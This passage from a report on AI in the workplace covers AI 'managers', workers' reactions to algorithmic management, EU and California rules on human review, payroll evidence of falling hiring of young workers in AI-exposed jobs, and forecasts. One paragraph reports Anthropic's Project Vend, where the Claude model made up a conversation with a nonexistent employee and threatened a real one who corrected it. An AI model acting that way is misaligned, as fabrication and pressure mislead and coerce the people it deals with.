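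The timing supports Amazon's account. GeekWire, a technology news site, traces the push for fewer managers to 2024, when Jassy was already complaining about slow decisions. But Jassy also told employees in June 2025 that AI agents would let Amazon employ fewer people in some jobs. Fortune (2025) pointed out that generative AI is good at many of a middle manager's daily tasks, such as summarizing meetings and writing status reports, but said it was unclear whether this had led to the layoffs. AI may have made it easier to remove managers, but there is no good evidence that Amazon's office workers now report to software.

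A company can cut managers without replacing them. If ten managers supervise seven people each and the company cuts three managers, the remaining seven can supervise ten each. Everyone still has a human boss, but the managers have more work. Software that drafts reports might help them with it, but that software doesn't supervise anyone.

The Uber example is weaker still, because the "Dara AI" chatbot helps employees practice and doesn't manage them. HCAMag's *Uber staff are using an AI clone of their CEO* reports that some employees modeled it on the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and use it to rehearse presentations before giving them to him. Khosrowshahi learned of it from a member of staff, according to Gülen (2026) in *Dara Khosrowshahi*. Uber's drivers would have been a better example than its office staff.

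ARY News also cited Workday, a business software company whose AI agents can handle expense reports. This is office administration rather than supervision, because the employee gives the agent work.

### How people react to algorithmic managers

People's reactions to algorithms that manage work depend a lot on the kind of decision. In an online experiment reported in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) asked participants to read about a decision at work, and varied at random whether a manager or an algorithm made it. Participants thought the algorithm was about as fair and trustworthy as the manager when it assigned tasks or set schedules, but less fair and trustworthy when it hired or evaluated people, partly because they doubted that it could judge human qualities.

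Quinnipiac described an AI program with the same duties that Lee's participants accepted, yet 80% of adults rejected it. One likely reason is the word "supervisor", which suggests someone who also judges performance and decides who gets promoted. Lee's participants also judged a single decision in a story, while Quinnipiac's respondents had to imagine a whole job. Lee's experiment took place years before ChatGPT, so participants may have pictured a simple scheduling program rather than a machine that talks.

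Workers sometimes prefer an algorithm to a person. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, ran a 15-day field experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba. Some workers got their lists of products to collect from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm, and others got them from a person, but the lists were assigned by the same rule in both groups. Workers in the machine group rated their assignments about one standard deviation fairer. If ratings follow a bell curve, the typical worker in that group would have given a higher fairness rating than 84% of the other group. The machine group also collected products about 16% to 18% faster.

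The rule was the same, so the difference must have come from what workers believed about it. They may have suspected a person of saving the easy lists for friends. This fits the views of the young Americans who hoped an AI boss would be fairer, and it suggests that whether people accept an AI boss depends on how much they trust the human alternative. The experiment was short, though, and a list of products matters less to a worker than a performance review or a dismissal.

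Job applicants can be open to AI too. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% chose the AI. AI interviews also led to 12% more job offers and 18% more people starting work.

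That is far above the 30% of Americans who were comfortable with AI screening job applications. The gap may partly reflect differences between countries. It may also be partly because the applicants wanted an interview soon, which gave them a practical reason to choose the AI. Human recruiters still made every final hiring decision, so the result is good evidence that people will talk to an AI when it is convenient, but it doesn't show that they would let it decide whether to hire them.

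People react worse to monitoring. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments comparing surveillance by an algorithm with surveillance by a person. In two of them, participants came up with ideas while being watched, and those watched by an algorithm performed worse and criticized the surveillance more. In another, 814 people imagined working in a call center. Those with algorithmic monitoring felt they had less autonomy and were more inclined to resist, but the effect was weaker when the stated purpose was to help them improve rather than to judge them. Employees' reactions to the same software could therefore depend on how their employer uses it.

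Electronic monitoring may not achieve much for employers. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) combined results from 94 samples with about 23,000 people. It found a correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance, which is effectively zero, and a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress. The average harm was also small, since a correlation of 0.11 explains only about 1% of the differences in stress between people. These averages can hide cases where monitoring helped a lot and others where it backfired.

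These studies mostly cover one duty at a time. *Project Vend* (2025) tested something closer to a general manager. The AI company Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose products, set prices and asked people at Andon Labs, a partner company, to restock the shelves. The shop lost money. At one point the model made up a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and when a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service.

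Anthropic used a model from early 2025, and AI agents have improved a lot since then, so the losses are a poor guide to how an AI manager would perform today. The dispute over restocking still illustrates why workers might want a human to appeal to, since an employee whose pay depended on the program couldn't laugh it off the way the people at Andon Labs could.

### Rules on human review

European law gives some workers that right of appeal, on paper. The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024 to improve conditions for people who work through apps. It includes rights to get information about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest those decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* also describes a presumption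 that a platform worker is an employee, which the platform can challenge with evidence.

Only four of the 27 member states wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (2026). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed their laws by the day before, and Lithuania appears to be the fourth, judging by Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About half of the remaining countries were debating legislation. A courier generally can't use a directive against a private company until national law includes it. Countries that missed the deadline risk fines, and Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) urged them to act quickly.

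The directive also covers only platform work, so it doesn't give these rights to a warehouse or office employee whose employer uses software to set shifts. Member states could go further, but in May 2026 the German government had no plans to, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive* (2026). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for a broader initiative on algorithmic management. The EU's AI Act already applies to some of the software, but not to tools that don't use AI.

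The United States has no equivalent national law, and relies on agency enforcement and state and local rules. In 2025, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 7, which its supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act". The bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, and required a human to review such decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, arguing that its restrictions were too broad and that it would require employers to notify workers about even harmless tools.

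California's privacy agency has taken a narrower approach. Regulations it finalized in September 2025 give businesses above a certain size until 1 January 2027 to comply with rules on automated decisions about hiring, pay, work assignments and dismissal. The rules apply when software replaces or largely replaces human judgment. Employers must notify workers and in some cases let them opt out, but they don't have to offer an opt-out if workers can appeal to a human with the power to change the decision.

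## What employment data and workers' own reports show

By mid-2026, economists had more than three years of employment records since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, enough to check whether job opportunities had begun to fall, as most Americans expect. In payroll records covering millions of US workers, employment has kept growing, even in the occupations where AI could do the most work. But in those occupations, employment has fallen among people in their early twenties, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. Researchers disagree about how much of that fall is due to AI.

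### How researchers look for an effect

Researchers have no record of which vacancies a company would have filled without AI. They therefore rank occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of each occupation's work AI could do or assist with, and compare employment or hiring in more and less exposed occupations before and after generative AI spread. If the two groups grew at similar rates before and the more exposed group then fell behind, AI is a possible reason. Brookings, a US think tank, says several high-profile studies take this approach.

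One widely used set of exposure scores comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had the AI model GPT-4 rate the tasks that O*NET, a US government database, lists for each occupation. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four scoring 1 and two scoring 0.5, would have an exposure of 5 out of 10, or 0.5. Software developers and customer service representatives score high, while cleaners and most manual workers score low. A high score doesn't mean AI will replace workers, because they may use the time saved to do more tasks.

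The comparison can mislead if something other than AI hit the exposed occupations harder. Researchers can rule out some of these shocks by comparing jobs within the same firm. If a bank freezes hiring because it is losing money, it will employ fewer tellers and fewer cleaners, so the freeze shouldn't change the ratio of tellers to cleaners. But this method can't rule out a shock that affects only the exposed jobs, such as customers switching to online banking.

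### Young workers in US payroll records

The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million US workers. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. ADP supports the researchers' lab at Stanford University and can review the paper, but only to prevent the release of confidential information.

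Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses.

Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The comparison is

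(1 − 0.11) / (1 + 0.10) = 0.81

so employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. This doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has kept widening, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

A large change among the young can barely show up in total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022. Closing the whole gap would therefore have added at most

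0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 = 0.012

or 1.2% to total employment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the gap to hiring. Since 2022, young people have become less likely to leave their jobs, whether by quitting or being dismissed, and the decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Hiring rates also fell, and fell further for young people in exposed occupations. Base pay has changed little in exposed occupations compared with others, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

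The type of AI use also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it themselves. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people commonly had Claude do the task. An increase of one standard deviation in this use went with a 10% lower change in employment at ages 22 to 25, but a less than 1% lower change at ages 41 and over. Where people mostly used Claude for help, young people's employment held up, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence of how AI may be affecting jobs. One company's users may not be typical, but higher interest rates and other general causes wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

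### Objections and replies

The table shows how the gap changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for other differences between occupations. It compares only the most and least exposed fifths, in firms with records going back to 2018, so the unadjusted figure differs slightly from 19%. The margins of error come from the study's standard errors.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Margin of error |
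| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −18 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15 points | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | ±10 |
| All three | −8 points | ±11 |

Higher interest rates discourage hiring, and the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and adjusting for this sensitivity doesn't change the gap. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. The adjustment may miss some of the effect on office jobs, because the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods.

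The gap in young people's employment between the occupations most and least exposed to AI could reflect earlier over-hiring, because technology companies hired heavily during the COVID-19 pandemic and then cut back. However, the gap is almost the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms. The timing also counts against this explanation. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and was back near its old level by November 2022. If this were only a correction for over-hiring, the relative decline should have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 or 18 points. Still, the decline began before ChatGPT was released, and whatever caused it may have continued.

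Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other measures of AI exposure. With each one, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth and grew in the least exposed ones. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one set of ratings, but the measures aren't independent, since they all tend to rank office work high and manual work low.

**Education.** Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap and makes it small enough to be due to chance. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers may have become less keen on recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be part of how AI affects jobs, because language models are good at the kind of written knowledge people learn in formal education. If so, the adjustment removes some of the effect they are trying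 to measure. They also find a gap in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, which disruption at universities can't easily explain. They treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

The study's evidence has become weaker once shocks to individual firms are taken into account. In its first version, from August 2025, comparisons within firms showed a relative decline in employment of about 11% for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations. With the same rules for choosing firms, the new data show a decline of about 5%, which could be due to chance. The decline in the second most exposed fifth is larger, at about 12%, and has held up better. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the largest decline in the most exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now lead with the 19% figure, which is not adjusted for shocks to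 firms.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the study's new version, cannot yet definitively answer whether AI is causing the changes.

### Other US evidence

The gap is much smaller in national data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths for the youngest workers was 13 points in the ADP records and 2 points in the Census Bureau survey. The plausible range for the 2-point estimate runs from a 5.5-point shortfall for the most exposed fifth to a 1-point advantage.

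Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey to account for immigration. Without weights, the gap in the survey is about 5 points. The two sources give similar gaps in professional, information and financial services (23 points in the ADP records and 21 in the survey) and differ most in education, health care and public administration. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and some young people may have found similar work in small or new firms outside it. The 19% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to all young Americans.

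Government records based on payrolls support the basic pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, used data that link workers to employers and measured exposure by industry and state instead of by occupation. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12% after adjustments in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. The decline came mainly from reduced hiring. Tucker estimates that changes in interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

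Hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is a little surprising if AI was the cause, since few companies had time to reorganize work around it. Some may have hired less because they expected to need fewer people. But Tucker found some evidence that trends had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic, and mentions remote work and rising education as possible reasons.

Lambert and Schindler (2026) make a stronger case for remote work as the cause. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, their analysis of online professional profiles and job advertisements found that AI exposure no longer predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires once they accounted for remote work. New recruits are harder to train at a distance, so employers who allow remote work may prefer experienced people. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on the ADP records,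 AI exposure still predicted a fall and remote work didn't. Some of the disagreement may arise because Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler used a measure of seniority in the role. Neither dataset covers the whole workforce, so the question remains open.

The European Central Bank's *AI and the US Labour Market* describes AI's effects on total employment as muted so far, but notes growing evidence of harm to junior workers in highly exposed occupations. According to a report covered by Hale (2026) in *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, AI isn't the main or only cause of graduate unemployment. The headline goes further than the report's claim, because AI could still be a smaller cause among several.

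### France and Canada

The French evidence is similar to the American evidence. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by France's central bank, the Banque de France, examined permanent contracts for young people. It covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The study used a language model to rate how far AI could do each occupation's tasks, allowing for the expertise, physical presence and human contact they require. Translators, journalists and word-processing operators were among the most exposed.

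Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the main results for people aged 21 to 29. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. Contract endings also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. According to the article, the drop in the most exposed occupations amounts to about 75,000 hires a year. If that figure covers the whole 28% fall, about a quarter of the drop would have happened even if hiring in these occupations had fallen by only 7.5%, as it did in the least exposed ones.

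The 28% fall in hires is not directly comparable with the 11% fall in employment in the ADP records, because hires count only the people who join, while employment counts everyone in a job. Suppose exposed occupations employ 1,000 young people, and 200 leave and 200 join each year. If departures fall by 23% and hires by 28%, then 154 leave and 144 join. That is 56 fewer hires, but employment shrinks by only 10 people, or 1%. Consistent with this, Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

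Departures also fell, and employers who lose fewer people need fewer replacements, so some of the fall in hiring might have occurred without AI. The fall in hiring could also have reduced departures, because people are less likely to quit when there are few openings elsewhere.

A November Statistics Canada study found that young people may be having more trouble getting a job, but not necessarily because of AI, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Head Topics reported that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little AI exposure, as it would in a general slowdown. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of AI exposure.

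Economists at the Bank of Canada looked at unemployed people instead and found a clearer link with exposure. People in highly exposed occupations have become less likely to find work than people in less exposed ones. The gap between the highest and lowest exposure levels grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. The rates at which people lost or left jobs were almost the same. The comparison starts before the pandemic, so it may include changes that predate ChatGPT, and the researchers cautioned that it doesn't show AI alone was responsible.

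| Study | Who and what | More exposed | Less exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employment, ages 22–25, US firms using ADP | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| Tucker | Employment, ages 22–24, US industries | Down 12% | Stable |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | Permanent hires, ages 21–29, France | Down 28% | Down 7.5% |

### What workers say has happened to them

Few workers say that AI has cost them a job. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist, commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026. He gives the results in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). Since 2023:

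- about 3% had lost a job because of AI
- about 6% had taken a job that didn't exist before AI, such as AI data labeler
- about 9% had received a promotion or advancement they believed was related to AI.

The 3% is small compared with normal turnover. US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1% of workers in an ordinary month. That adds up to around 40 layoffs for every 100 jobs since the start of 2023, with some people losing more than one job.

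Dixon surveyed only people with jobs, so he missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. This probably makes less difference than it seems. The unemployment rate was 4.1% in July 2026. If a third of unemployed people had lost a job to AI, the figure for workers and unemployed people together would be

0.959 × 3% + 0.041 × 33% = 4.2%

People who had given up looking for work could raise it further, and Dixon notes that the workforce was shrinking.

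Errors that inflate the reported losses could matter more. A result of 3% represents fewer than 40 people. If 1% of respondents clicked "yes" without reading the question, they would account for a third of the reported losses. YouGov's panel members volunteer to take surveys, so they may use AI more than other workers do.

Subtracting the 3% from the 6% doesn't show whether AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed. Someone who moves from an ordinary programming job to a new AI job counts toward the 6%, even if the old employer never replaces them. The payroll studies find the largest effect in reduced hiring, but the survey can't count the jobs people would otherwise have been offered. A graduate who gets no reply to an application rarely knows whether the employer chose someone else or dropped the vacancy because of AI.

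In a poll of young adults, the same share, 3%, said their employer had replaced them with AI. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports the survey of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34, which Axios and the polling company Generation Lab conducted at almost the same time as Dixon's. Another 24% knew someone who had been replaced. Axios combined the two groups for its main finding that 27% believed they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI.

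The 24% doesn't imply that job losses are more common than the 3% suggests, because each person knows many others. If 3% of people have lost a job to AI, the chance that at least one of nine acquaintances has is

1 − 0.97⁹ = 0.24

or 24%. Most young adults know more than nine people well enough to hear about a lost job, so the result is, if anything, lower than one would expect. Several people may also know the same unlucky friend. Stories like these can still make job losses seem common, which may be one reason so many people are pessimistic about the job market while few have lost a job themselves.

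### Why layoffs are hard to attribute

Workers usually have to guess why they lost a job. An employer may cut a team because sales are falling, then buy AI software to help the remaining staff cope. Those laid off could reasonably blame AI, although they would have lost their jobs anyway. Others may lose work to AI without knowing it, as when a translation agency stops sending jobs to a freelancer or a company loses customers to a competitor that uses AI. Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, told Axios that it is "easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause" when people are unhappy about so much else. In the same poll, 48% rated the economy as poor.

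Employers know more about their reasons, but they have an interest in how they present them. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient with AI than that it hired too many people or that demand is weak. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that the first layoffs attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT, but that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. A company worried about its reputation might instead avoid mentioning AI. Amazon's explanations of its job cuts have moved between AI, bureaucracy and culture, so a single company statement is weak evidence of the cause.

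Counts of layoff announcements have the same problem. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tallies the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Dixon cites one of its 2026 reports, in which AI was the leading reason for the fifth month in a row. But an announcement is a plan, which a company may carry out over several years, partly by not replacing people who leave. The counts also leave out hiring elsewhere in the same company. And a company may cite AI when it is cutting staff to pay for AI investment, even if no software is doing their work.

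Neither the ADP records nor the Canadian data show more people leaving exposed occupations, though they should if AI were already causing large numbers of layoffs. However, a study of California unemployment insurance claims, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed occupations. These layoffs may be real but too few or too recent to affect the broader figures.

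### How well the data fit the poll

If hiring has fallen but layoffs haven't risen, that would fit both Gen Z's pessimism about job opportunities in Quinnipiac's poll and most workers' lack of worry about their own jobs. The US and French studies both find less hiring without more departures, and the Bank of Canada found something similar among unemployed people. In the Axios poll, 78% of young adults said it would be somewhat or very difficult to find a job if they were looking.

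The data give weaker support to the idea that AI has caused this combination, or that it explains people's answers. Hiring has slowed in less exposed occupations too, and a young person who can't find work will be pessimistic whatever the cause. Pessimism also doesn't follow exposure very closely. Blue-collar workers were as likely as white-collar workers to expect fewer job opportunities, although AI can do very little of the work many of them do. Two-thirds of baby boomers expected fewer opportunities, although older workers in exposed occupations have seen no comparable decline. In 2017, years before any of these changes, most Americans expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created.

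The difference between men and women in the poll fits the employment data somewhat better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that women work in more AI-exposed occupations than men at every age, and that employment fell more steeply among young women than young men. In Quinnipiac's poll, women were more concerned than men about their own jobs. Exposure can't explain all of that gap, since most of the women in the poll were older than the group in which employment fell.

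Workers' concern about their own jobs rose by 9 points in the year to March 2026, even though the payroll records show no rise in departures from exposed jobs. Some workers may have been reacting to news reports or expecting layoffs later. They may also have noticed that similar work had become harder to find, as it has for people in exposed occupations in Canada. That would make losing a job worse even if the risk of dismissal had not changed.

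## Economic theory and expert forecasts

The payroll records cover generative AI's first few years, while most answers to Quinnipiac's job-opportunities question are about the future. Economic theory can explain what the number of jobs in 2035 will depend on, but it can't predict the number itself. The explanation makes it easier to judge the forecasts that economists and AI researchers have made.

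### When automation reduces work

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks instead of something a machine either can or can't do. A translator, for example, drafts a text, checks technical terms and answers the client's questions. The employer uses a person or a machine for each task, depending on which is cheaper.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use this approach to separate forces that push employment in opposite directions. A machine that takes over a task displaces the people who did it. But it also lowers costs, so customers buy more and demand rises for the people doing the remaining tasks. Technology can also create new tasks that suit people better than machines, as computers did for database administrators. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, because it brings labor back into production.

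Suppose an industry translates 10,000 documents a week (all the numbers in this example are invented). Each document takes two hours of work at $40 an hour, plus $20 of other costs, and sells for $100. The industry employs 500 people, who each work 40 hours a week. AI then halves the labor needed to one hour per document, and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, so the price falls to $60. Employment is now

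jobs = documents sold × 1 hour / 40 hours

and depends on how many more documents customers buy at the lower price. Economists measure this response by its elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. For larger price changes the formula is

new sales = old sales × (old price / new price)^elasticity

| Customers' response | Elasticity | Documents a week | Jobs |
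| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | – | 10,000 | 500 |
| Weak | 0.5 | 12,910 | 323 |
| Sales double | 1.36 | 20,000 | 500 |
| Strong | 2 | 27,780 | 694 |

Each document needs half as much labor, so sales have to double to keep everyone employed.

The size of the saving matters as much as how customers respond to lower prices. If the AI software cost $38 per document, the price would fall only to $98. Even with an elasticity of 2, customers would buy only 10,412 documents, and employment would drop to 260. AI that is barely cheaper than people can therefore eliminate more jobs in an industry than much cheaper AI.

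Jobs lost in one industry can reappear in others. In the weak case, customers' spending on translation falls from $1 million a week to about $775,000, which leaves them about $225,000 a week to spend elsewhere. If the businesses that receive that money also spend 80% of their revenue on staff at $40 an hour, they can support about 113 jobs, compared with the 177 translation jobs lost. Suppliers may hire people too, and new tasks may appear, such as checking AI translations of contracts. But the former translators won't necessarily get these jobs.

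The balance between these forces became less favorable to workers before language models arrived. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that US employment grew more slowly over the three decades before their study because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while the reinstatement effect weakened and productivity grew more slowly.

### Past fears of mass unemployment

Around 40% of American workers had farm jobs in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today. People don't eat twice as much when food becomes cheaper, so farming resembled the weak case in the example. But families spent the savings on other things, and total employment grew. In 1964, fear of automation led the US government to set up a national commission on the subject. The number of Americans with jobs has more than doubled since.

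Economists often cite the cash machine, which, as Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast* notes, did not eliminate bank tellers. Cash machines let each branch employ fewer tellers, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Teller jobs fell later, when customers moved to online banking and needed fewer branches. The example shows that automating part of a job can leave employment intact until another technology removes the need for the rest.

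*AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that major technologies have displaced some occupations and created others, but that AI differs from many of them because it affects the cognitive work of highly educated people. It leaves open whether new occupations will appear quickly enough to offset the losses.

The historical record is good evidence that people who predict mass unemployment tend to overlook new demand and new tasks, but it is weaker evidence about a machine that can do nearly everything. Farm workers could move to factories because tractors couldn't assemble cars. If AI could do nearly all tasks as cheaply and reliably as people, it could also do most of the new ones, including checking the contracts in the translation example. Demand could then grow enormously without creating much work for people. No past technology came close to doing nearly all tasks, so past recoveries can't show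 what would happen.

Some work would probably remain even then. People may want a human nurse, priest or football player. The supply of chips and electricity is also limited, so it could make sense to use AI where it has the largest advantage over people and leave other tasks to them. A lawyer who types faster than any assistant still hires one, because an hour of legal work is worth more than an hour of typing. Under this principle, which economists call comparative advantage, people could still find work, but it wouldn't necessarily pay enough to live on.

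### Fewer jobs or lower pay

AI can reduce what workers earn without reducing the number of jobs. If AI could do an hour of a translator's work for $3, few customers would pay a person $40 for the same result. For a whole economy, the relationship is

jobs = total income × workers' share of income / average pay

Suppose an island earns $100 million a year and 60% of it goes to workers, enough to pay 1,000 people $60,000 each. Automation raises the island's income to $110 million but cuts the workers' share to 50%, or $55 million. Employers could pay about 917 people the old wage or keep all 1,000 at $55,000. If new tasks then raised the workers' share to 55%, it would pay for 1,008 jobs at the old wage.

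Minimum wages, contracts and custom make pay slow to fall, so a sudden drop in demand for workers is more likely to reduce employment than pay at first. Pay can adjust over a longer period. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) notes that in standard models, rapid technological change can raise or lower employment in the short run but leaves it unchanged in the long run. It also cites a model by Korinek (2024) of an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms most workers at most tasks. In that model, productivity could grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute income.

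Quinnipiac asked only about the number of job opportunities. Someone who expected AI to halve pay but leave the number of jobs unchanged should have answered that AI would not make much of a difference.

### What AI experts and economists expect

In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked AI experts and the public how AI would affect the number of US jobs over the next 20 years. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 39% of the experts expected fewer jobs, 19% expected more and about a third expected little difference. Among the public, 64% expected fewer jobs and 5% expected more.

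Pew found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and 1,013 of them took part. Their answers represent only those 1,013 people, because there is no reliable count of all AI experts to weight the results to. Many probably know more about what AI can do than about how labor markets adjust. They also answered more than two years ago. Pew's figure for the public has since risen to 71%, and the experts may have become more pessimistic too.

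The experts were optimistic about total employment, though many expected AI to reduce jobs in particular occupations. Seventy-three percent expected fewer cashiers, the same share as among the public, and about half or more expected fewer journalists, software engineers and factory workers. Sixty-two percent expected fewer truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, perhaps because the experts were more likely to think AI could already drive better than people. Jobs can decline in all these occupations without falling overall if other work grows, as it did after farming declined.

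Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in January 2025. They gave one forecast based on what they expected to happen and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

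| Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 61.0% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 62.0% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Much of the expected fall is due to the aging population rather than AI. To isolate AI's effect, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts for rapid and slow AI progress. The forecasts for 2050 differ by 4.2 percentage points, equivalent to about 11 million of today's 270 million adults, which the researchers round to 10 million lost jobs.

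That number applies only if AI progresses rapidly, which economists gave a 14% chance. Their overall forecast for 2050 is 0.9 points below their slow-progress forecast, a difference of about 2.4 million people. But their slow-progress forecast, 59.2%, is far below the Congressional Budget Office's projection of roughly 62.2%, which *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) cites. The economists' overall forecast is nearly 4 points below that projection, so the estimated number of jobs lost to AI depends heavily on what would have happened without it.

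A falling participation rate also isn't the same as job loss, because the rate falls when someone retires early after their investments do well, but not when someone is laid off and looks for another job. If AI progress is rapid, economists expect unemployment of about 6% in 2050 as well as lower participation. Together these would leave about 52% of adults in work, compared with about 60% in early 2025.

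In their overall forecast, the economists expected white-collar jobs to rise from 20.4% of the labor force to 22% by 2050 and blue-collar jobs to fall to 11%. Even with rapid AI progress, they expected the white-collar share to stay at about 20% and the blue-collar share to fall to 8%. There was no clear relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and whether they expected it to grow by 2030.

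Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) attributes the forecasts to "US economists", but only 35% of the 69 economists were from North America, and only two came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. Only about 3% of the economists and AI experts invited completed the survey, and weighting the economists by experience and region can't correct for all the ways they differed from other economists. The survey is still the most useful evidence of what economists expect, because its questions cover both the size of the effect and the likelihood of each outcome.

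### How soon AI could match professionals

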